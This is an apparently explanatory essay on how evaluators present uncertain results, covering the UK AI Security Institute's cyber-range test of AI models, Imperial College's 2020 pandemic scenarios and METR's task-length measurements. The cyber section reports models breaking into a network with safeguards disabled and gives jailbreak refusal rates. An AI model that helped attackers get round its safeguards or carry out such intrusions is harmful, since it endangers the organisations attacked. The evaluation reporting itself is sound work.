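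The safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. Turning them off is the right way to measure a hazard, because otherwise the test would measure refusals as well as ability. But the risk depends on how many attackers can get the same help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that got through can't be converted into a probability of attack, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request, but a whole attack needs many successful requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk.

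Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. The institute therefore made no claim about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network. How much this matters depends on the organisation. A bank with a round-the-clock security team would have most of a day to notice an intruder working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, while a small manufacturer with only one IT manager might not notice a Friday evening intrusion until Monday.

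The setup error let the models reach internal systems that the institute had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no login details. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network, which security testers call "assumed compromise". The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

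This error weakens the institute's statement that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much and probably more. As Barnett and Thiergart argued, that is usually right for a successful test, and the institute noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. But the error made the test easier than the institute intended, so the results set a floor only for what the models can do from inside a network, not from outside.

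*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from the technical paper. The institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. These last features could have made the test easier or harder, because a small network is easier to navigate but offers fewer ways in.

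These details matter because the "Critical" rating depends on the word "hardened". Irregular, another evaluator, tested one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of time, and no agreed scale exists for comparing how hardened the targets were. A reader could accept all of the institute's measurements and still doubt that they support the rating, if they think a network with a configuration error and a missing Windows protection isn't hardened.

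The institute disclosed the error itself. It had been similarly open about an incident during its own cyber tests in July, and *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (Public Digital, 2026) praised it for that. But it discloses the error late in the blog. In the paragraph after the results, the institute writes that the models could "successfully compromise a more secure network without human help", without mentioning that they started partway in.

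Repeating the test on a repaired range before publishing would have cost about $2,000 in computing, based on 12 runs at the median price. The original tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, from 10 to 13 November, but repairing and checking the network may have taken much longer. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it was already in use, and publishing on 1 December with the error disclosed was a reasonable choice. The claim about breaking in without help is still provisional, though, and the institute could have said so briefly in the introduction.

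### What 12 successes in 12 runs can show

A model that sometimes fails can still have a perfect record. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹². For a model that fails one time in ten, this is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

The lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which a perfect record would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

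p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results are therefore compatible with a true rate between about 74% (76% by the Wilson method) and 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the lower end is about 72%.

For most purposes, the difference between 74% and 100% is unimportant. An attacker with a 74% chance of success who tries twice will succeed at least once about 93% of the time, provided the first failure doesn't alert anyone.

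The setup error matters far more, and the interval doesn't account for it. All the runs took place on the misconfigured network. The true success rate on a repaired network might be 95% or 5%, and the 12 results don't indicate which. More runs on the faulty network would only have given a more precise estimate of how often the model succeeds with the advantage the error gave it.

The comparison between models is more reliable. The error seems to have given all three the same advantage, so it can't easily explain why two of them succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. If Sol also had 12 runs, the interval for its true success rate would run from 0% to 26%, far below the other two. But the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

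### The April test of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute presented Zero Energy as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". In the results it published that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, which no earlier model had done. That range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

Mythos Preview's record was much less consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra's. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. These results show that all three models can complete the range, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at it than the first. The 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to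 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally able, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a better sign of progress.

Zero Energy addresses an obvious objection to the April result, that success on a weakly defended network with a planted route is weak evidence about how a model would do against a well-run company. But it doesn't measure how far the models advanced between April and December. The institute can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it has not published results for Mythos Preview or any other company's model on the new range. If Mythos Preview could have beaten Zero Energy in April, part of the apparent advance would come from the change of test. The best evidence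 of how fast models are improving is the comparison on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and the two newer models.

### Which caveats reached the headlines

Six headlines from the first two days made it clear that the models had beaten a test rather than broken into a real company, but none mentioned the safeguards, the missing defenders or the setup error.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) emphasised speed, as did Constantin's headline. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) emphasised how quickly the range had become obsolete. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the number of successful runs and was the closest of the six to the institute's own title. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security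 test* (The News International, 2026) was the most alarming. Only Zorz's headline mentioned the NCSC's advice.

Of the six articles, only Constantin's had a caveat in the line directly below the headline ("with safeguards off"). Further down, Zorz and EconoTimes each described all three conditions, and EconoTimes did so in a very short article. Thesis9, writing three days after the announcement, put all three in its opening paragraph. Specialist and business reporters included the caveats, but put them where someone scrolling through headlines wouldn't see them.

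The "five hours" in two of the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The News International also compared the five hours with the five months that human experts needed to design the range. As Thesis9 pointed out, those are the time to pass a test and the time to build it, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

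All of this material came from the institute, which published the fastest time and the five months of work. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through them the first time we tested", but his post mentioned none of the conditions. Constantin's headline borrowed the phrase, and the summary line under Shanklin's used de Zoete's remark that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". An evaluator can predict that headlines will come from its most quotable sentence. If de Zoete had written that the models got in every time "with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network", at least those two conditions might have been reported with the result.

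### How the NCSC turned the result into advice

The institute's expertise is in testing models, while the NCSC knows how British organisations protect their networks and how often attackers get in. Peter Haigh set out what the result meant for those organisations in the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes in detail. The NCSC told organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online, to install security updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and to replace old systems that nobody can update or monitor. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

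The NCSC also made a judgement about risk that the institute's test could not have supported. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned readers not to conclude that AI can already reliably break into every well-defended organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

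Publishing this judgement on the same day as the hazard finding was an improvement on IARC's handling of meat, but the wording is still vague. "Possible" and "likely" are different degrees of likelihood, and "a proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. The head of a hospital trust can tell that her organisation is safer if it meets the standards, but not how much safer.

The NCSC's most useful addition was its forecast that models with public weights would probably reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. It cited the institute's reporting that these models trail the most capable ones by four to six months. The risk is limited now mainly because the result depended on disabled safeguards, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so attackers will then be able to meet that condition themselves. A caveat of this kind should come with a date, because a company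 that is reassured by "safeguards off" in December 2026 may be wrong by the following summer.

Evidence from real attacks supports the advice independently of Zero Energy. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of known flaws. Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency explained that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap public models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The harm the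 NCSC could see in November came from attackers using ordinary models against neglected networks, which prompt updates would help protect.

When two agencies publish on the same day, people may mistake their reports for independent evidence. The NCSC had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and it relied on the institute's results. Suppose a company director starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the best models can break into hardened networks, and considers an official report of success four times as probable if they can. After one report, she should raise her estimate to 80%. If she treats the NCSC's post as a second, independent report, she will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 94%, although nobody has run a second test. The NCSC's knowledge of real networks is a good reason for her to change her view of the risk, but it adds little evidence about what the models can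 do.

Wording can also get stronger when other agencies repeat a finding. The institute wrote of a "rapid advance", which the NCSC's title called a "major step change" that "demands a response". A British government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, had already credited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 with a "step-change" in cyber capabilities, citing the institute's evaluations. There may well have been two step changes in one year, but if officials use the same phrase for both, a security manager cannot tell which was larger or whether the second requires anything the first did not.

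A joint announcement also makes an error harder to correct. If the models fail when the institute tests them from outside a repaired network, the institute will owe its readers a correction, and the NCSC will have to decide whether its own title is still justified. The NCSC's advice would need little change, because it is based mostly on attacks that are already happening.

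## Imperial College's pandemic model of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published estimates of how many people COVID-19 might kill in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. The best-known figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, was the estimate for a scenario in which nobody did anything to slow the virus. Many people took it for a forecast, and critics still cite it as a failed prediction.

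### What the team simulated

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) adapted a computer simulation designed for influenza pandemics. The program, CovidSim, creates an artificial population from census data and places each person in a household and, depending on age, a school or workplace. Infected people can pass the virus to others in those places or in the wider community. In the simulation, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

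The projected number of deaths depended mainly on two inputs. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The team estimated it at 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. The team estimated it at 0.9%, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.4% to 1.4%. The estimates by age ranged from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over.

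A reader can roughly reproduce the headline figure by hand. If everyone mixes evenly, the share of the population that eventually catches the virus, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z).

For an R0 of 2.4, z is about 88%. The simulation gave 81%, probably because real people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths.

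The simulation, which used a separate fatality ratio for each age group, projected 510,000 deaths. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his team later obtained almost identical results for the UK from a much simpler model. Anyone who accepted the two inputs and assumed that nobody would act would have arrived at roughly half a million deaths.

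### Deaths under three policies

The team compared doing nothing with two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic, but each case still infects more than one other person on average, so the virus spreads until enough people are immune. Suppression brings that average below one, so cases fall.

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
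| Best mitigation package | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression, over two years | 8,700 to 98,000 | No total given |

The best mitigation package combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households, and social distancing for people over 70. It halved deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but that peak was still eight times what hospitals could provide. Ferguson and colleagues therefore concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

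The suppression range in the table assumes an R0 of 2.4. The lowest figure is for starting early with four measures, including school closures and social distancing for everyone, and the highest is for starting late and leaving schools open. Suppression would also require the country to maintain social distancing for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

### How a scenario became a forecast

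Ferguson later clearly distinguished scenarios from forecasts, adding that forecasts of an epidemic usually cover no more than a few weeks. But his team had blurred the difference in 2020. They called the absence of any precautions "unlikely", then wrote several sentences later that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths, which reads as a forecast when quoted alone.

The government's web page for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020) warned that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and that new evidence might supersede it. These warnings about the quality of the evidence are useful, but the page didn't mention that the death figures were conditional.

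Some journalists made clear that the highest death estimates assumed no major government action. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that more than half a million people could die in Britain "with no mitigating measures at all". The headline of CleanTechnica's *Imperial College Epidemiologists Report Forecasts Up To 2.2 Million COVID-19 Deaths* called the 2.2 million figure a forecast, but the article explained that it applied only if governments took no drastic measures. But Dyne (2020), in *London’s Imperial College predicts millions to die from coronavirus pandemic in UK*, described the 250,000 deaths under mitigation as the team's best case, although the suppression figures were far lower.

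The confusion soon led to a false story that Ferguson had retracted his estimate. In late March, after the first lockdown had begun, he told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths might stay below 20,000 with the new restrictions. The Daily Wire, an American news site, reported that he had drastically revised his model. Ferguson replied that the two figures described different policies and that his estimate for an epidemic without restrictions had not changed, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020). The lower figure was much closer to a forecast because it described the policy the country was following, but it was too low: about 40,000 people had died by the end of June.

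### Was the model wrong?

The model's figure of 500,000 deaths was for a scenario in which neither the government nor the public acted to slow the spread. In reality, the government closed schools and restricted social contact within days, and many people had already begun to stay at home. Critics often call the figure a failed prediction, but the actual death toll can't show whether it was wrong.

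For the same reason, the eventual death tolls are not evidence that the model was right. By the spring of 2023, about 230,000 death certificates in the UK mentioned COVID-19, and the American toll exceeded 1.1 million. These totals are close to the model's figures for mitigation only by coincidence. The mitigation scenario described one epidemic lasting months, while the actual deaths came over three years, with repeated lockdowns, new variants and vaccines.

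Other people can test a scenario's inputs, which limits the numbers a modeller can credibly publish. The input that matters most for total deaths is the fatality ratio. According to Ferguson, later studies put it at about 1% in Britain's first wave, close to the 0.9% his team had used. He says R0 was about 2.8 to 3, higher than they had assumed. He also says they overestimated how long patients would stay in critical care and the share of infected people who would need hospital treatment, which they put at 4.4% instead of about 3%. Ferguson is defending his own work here, but he reports errors in both directions.

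Places with weaker restrictions offer another rough test of the model's projection. Bulgaria lifted most of its restrictions before the autumn of 2020. Ferguson reports that deaths above the normal level amounted to about 0.25% of its population in November and December and another 0.2% between March and May 2021. The same share of Britain's population would be roughly 290,000 people. Bulgaria has a different health system and still had some precautions, so the comparison can't confirm the projected 510,000 deaths, but it suggests that a toll in the hundreds of thousands was plausible.

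The suppression scenarios are the closest to what Britain did, and they were too optimistic. The epidemic was further advanced than the team realised. By 22 March, weekly critical care admissions had already passed the highest threshold at which the team had simulated restrictions starting. Ferguson acknowledges that these scenarios predicted too few deaths for the first wave, though they overestimated peak demand for critical care.

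*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that the program would have forecast later events well with a higher R0. That supports the program's design, but the researchers chose that value knowing what had happened.

### Publishing and checking the code

Imperial published its results without the computer code behind them. Ferguson describes the original code as "relatively monolithic". With support from Microsoft and GitHub, a site for sharing software, his team reorganised it and published it in April. They then added the scripts and settings that others needed to repeat the March calculations.

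Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the model's code for CODECHECK, a project in which independent reviewers do this for research papers. He obtained the report's results, as Imperial College London announced in *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May, more than nine weeks after the first lockdown began.

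Eglen's check answered the suspicion that the published numbers didn't come from the program. But he used the reorganised code, and the University of Cambridge noted that he had not reviewed the epidemiology. Reproducing a program's results doesn't show that its assumptions about how people behave are right.

### How far the results could move

A later study, by a team that included Wouter Edeling of the Dutch mathematics and computer science institute CWI, tested how much the results depended on the program's inputs. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* describes how, after discussions with Imperial, the researchers selected 60 of the program's 940 inputs and varied them by up to 20%. For the final analysis they kept the 19 that had the most effect and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

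Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: how far social distancing reduced contacts, how quickly people with symptoms began to isolate, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The first two concern human behaviour, about which the Imperial team had little evidence in March 2020.

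Imperial had reported 8,700 deaths for the first scenario, which combined all four measures with an early start. The new study's average was almost twice as high, with a small chance of a total five or six times as high. The researchers also compared the relative spread of the inputs and results by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This ratio was about 0.2 for the inputs, but 0.6 for deaths in the first scenario and 0.4 in the second, so uncertainty grew two- to threefold between input and output.

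Suppression results are this sensitive because a small change in transmission can decide whether an epidemic shrinks or grows. After ten rounds of transmission, which take about two months, new infections fall to 35% of their starting level if each case infects 0.9 others, but rise to 259% if each infects 1.1. In Imperial's tables, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths with no action by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, but more than doubled deaths under the strictest policy with an early start, from 5,600 to 12,000.

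Even the wide ranges in the new study didn't include the actual outcome. Both scenarios underestimated deaths, partly because the simulated epidemic took off too late. Varying the inputs couldn't correct for that, just as running the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test more times couldn't correct for its setup error.

The Imperial team could have published a range for the no-action scenario in March. Deaths in that scenario are proportional to the fatality ratio, so the team's own interval of 0.4% to 1.4% implies between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths. They gave the interval in a table of inputs and the estimate of 510,000 deaths in the results, and left readers to combine them. Ferguson concedes that they could have stated the proportionality explicitly. A range would also have strengthened their main argument, which was much more secure than the death estimate. Ferguson says that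 mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even with a fatality ratio of 0.3%.

### Forecasts that claimed to predict

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington did publish forecasts. At first, its researchers fitted a curve to reported deaths, guided by places where the epidemic had already peaked, and assumed that social distancing would continue. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete also use a fitted trend, but that trend keeps rising.

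On 26 March 2020, IHME forecast about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. On 8 April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000 by early August, with an interval of 31,000 to 127,000. The death toll passed 60,000 before the end of April. On 4 May, after adding a model of transmission, IHME raised the forecast to about 134,000. By early August roughly 155,000 Americans had died.

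Forecasters should revise their figures as data arrive, so frequent revision isn't itself a fault. The more serious problem was that the uncertainty interval narrowed in April and moved away from the eventual outcome, because it didn't allow for the possibility that the curve had the wrong shape. The early curves fell about as fast as they rose, but in many states deaths declined slowly after the peak. A governor who planned for the April upper limit would have planned for too few deaths.

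Still, IHME's forecasts had one advantage over Imperial's no-action scenario. They were predictions for specific dates, so within weeks anyone could see that they were failing.

### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England. At the press conference, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of possible winter deaths from several modelling groups. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000 deaths a day in December.

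Someone had already leaked a slide with this modelling to the BBC. Officials had asked the groups on 9 October for "reasonably bad" winter scenarios to help with planning, but Ferguson, whose team had supplied another of the curves, said that the slide purported to show "forecasts". By the end of the month, the results were more than two weeks old, and they predated the system of local restrictions that England introduced on 14 October. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, never considered the results.

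The highest curve also implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, roughly four times the actual number. The government could have compared the curve with current deaths before showing the chart, even though nobody could test what it projected under a policy that was never followed. Vallance told MPs on 3 November that he had presented the curve as an old scenario, and that he regretted it if this had not come across.

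Ferguson supported the lockdown but thought the use of the chart "problematic". He would have preferred ministers to rely on newer projections covering only the next few weeks, which showed hospital admissions passing their April level by mid-November without tighter restrictions. Vallance had spent most of his presentation on these projections, but they contained a mistake. The government corrected them within days, lowering the top of the range for daily deaths in early December from about 1,500 to 1,000. The correction didn't affect the 4,000 curve, but anyone who saw only a headline about corrected lockdown figures could easily have assumed it did.

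On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, part of the UK Statistics Authority, criticised the government for not consistently publishing the information behind its figures in good time. It warned that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence in official statistics. The regulator could make this criticism without deciding whether the lockdown was justified, because people can't judge a curve without knowing its date and assumptions.

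### What the Inquiry heard and found

Modellers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they had often worked without knowing what the government wanted. Graham Medley, who chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, testified that ministers had not shared their policies or explained what outcome they would consider a success, openDemocracy reported. Ferguson said that if the government had decided early on not to let the health service exceed its capacity, modellers could have concentrated on ways to avoid that.

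He also thought that officials and ministers generally understood the limits of long-term scenarios, with the October chart as a possible exception, but that the public had more difficulty. He said some newspapers would take the highest number on a graph and call it a prediction. Projections for a few weeks ahead caused less trouble because people understood that these assumed the current rate of spread would continue.

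The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. Based on a model, the report concluded that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported criticism that people were treating models as definitive verdicts on history.

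The critics have a point about the estimate's certainty, but not about the use of models. Nobody can observe what would have happened after an earlier lockdown, so any estimate must come from some kind of model. The estimate of 23,000 depends on how people would have behaved a week earlier, when fewer of them knew someone who was ill. It needs a range and stated assumptions as much as the estimate of 510,000 did.

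### Speed and open debate

The case for publishing quickly is that the epidemic was growing fast. Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling about every four days, so a week's delay would have multiplied them by more than three. Waiting for the code check would have delayed publication by ten weeks. He argues that "best efforts" modelling is far better than none in a crisis, particularly when several groups can compare results. A separate team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had reached very similar conclusions.

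Publication also let outsiders see work that had been informing policy in private. SAGE had been discussing Imperial's simulations since February, and by 13 March its minutes recorded public pressure to release the modelling.

The case against the report is that it made one policy look like a scientific result. The team stated that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, yet they called suppression the only viable one. That conclusion follows only if overwhelming the hospitals is unacceptable. Most people would agree that it is, but that is still a political judgement. Ferguson believes that scientific advisers shouldn't campaign for particular policies. He accepts that the sentence about suppression proposed one, but says it reflected a decision the government had in effect made the day before.

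The team also left out options and effects that might have changed the comparison. They mentioned South Korea's testing and contact tracing but didn't simulate it, and they didn't model how people would change their behaviour without being ordered to. Outsiders couldn't easily add these without the code. Ferguson recalls that even inside the advisory system, exhausted scientists sometimes felt it would be "churlish" to point out problems in each other's work.

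Debate had been narrow before the report appeared. On 25 February, Imperial showed SAGE simulations that included measures strict enough to stop the epidemic growing. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, worried that these would push the epidemic into the following winter. For the next two weeks SAGE asked mainly for ways to flatten the peak. By 11 March modellers were debating suppression in emails, and Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw Imperial's slides comparing suppression with mitigation on 15 March. The published report let people outside government examine that comparison, but it was not what reopened the question inside government.

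Imperial was therefore right to publish on 16 March. The team could have fixed the report's worst omissions within hours. They could have put "if nobody changes their behaviour" in the same sentence as the 510,000 deaths, stated the range of 230,000 to 790,000, and called suppression the only strategy they had examined that would keep hospitals within capacity. They could also have released the untidy code with a warning. Critics would have found faults in it, as they did in the tidier version, but they could have started looking before the lockdown instead of a month into it.

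## METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, published a chart showing that the length of programming tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hours of work are easier to picture than a test score, and the chart soon spread beyond specialists. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described how optimists used it to argue that machines would soon match skilled people, and others to argue that catastrophe was near. METR's tests support neither conclusion. METR has also had to correct its numbers, and by May 2026 the best models exceeded what the test could measure.

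### What a time horizon measures

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

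A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks has four times the influence of a single task instead of 16.

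Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 56% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 70 minutes. A manager who needs the model to succeed four times in five would therefore use the 70-minute figure rather than the 12-hour one, which is the task length at which the model is predicted to fail half the time.

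A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

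### How METR calculates the interval

METR calculates its 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates running the study again with different tasks. A program draws at random from METR's 80 or so families of tasks, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks within each family, and then with the model's attempts at each task. It fits the curve to the resulting data and records h. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval.

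The interval therefore shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the online forum LessWrong, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.

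### From five hours to "at least" 16

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original estimate | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with more tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

METR reported the last of these results in May 2026 and described it as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than about 30, so the top of the interval, 55 hours, is longer than any task tested. On 8 May METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

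A rough calculation suggests that the longest tasks do little to distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 50-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the first should complete 42% of 20-hour tasks and the second 63%. Out of five such tasks, that is about two successes compared with three. Shorter tasks help to tell the models apart, but using them to estimate a 50-hour horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to "something like eight or 20 hours" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

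"At least 16 hours" was a good label because it made clear that the number partly reflected the limits of the test. METR could have used similar wording for Opus 4.6 three months earlier. The upper end of that model's interval was more than twice the length of the longest task, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the tasks as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of them.

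METR could also have put a simpler result beside the estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She found this more informative than the exact horizon. The count also doesn't depend on which curve METR fits. Another option is to publish a range without a central figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for a different test, in which a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could do most of those tasks too, so the paper gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

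### Longer tasks and other measures

Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculated. Few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it. Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" means much at that length, because people can divide a month of programming into smaller jobs and work on them in parallel. A model that could reliably do each job might complete the whole project without greater ability.

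METR has tried several other approaches. Its research index lists an April 2026 test called MirrorCode, in which AI agents completed some programming tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. In July, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how well a model can optimise something, and tried it on a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

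Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the largest update on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that a program can't score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the rising curve doesn't show two weaker results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

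Newsroom America also wrote that the original chart showed task length doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven. Four months is close to a later estimate that covers only models released since 2023.

### A revision in January and a correction in March

In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks from its original 170 and added 73, bringing the total to the current 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR published the old and new estimates side by side. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR explained that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly too.

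In this revision, METR listed seven models with both old and new estimates, and six of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This is limited reassurance, because METR kept 155 of the old tasks, while the intervals allow for an entirely new set. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimated times are systematically too high or too low, the recent acceleration could be partly an error.

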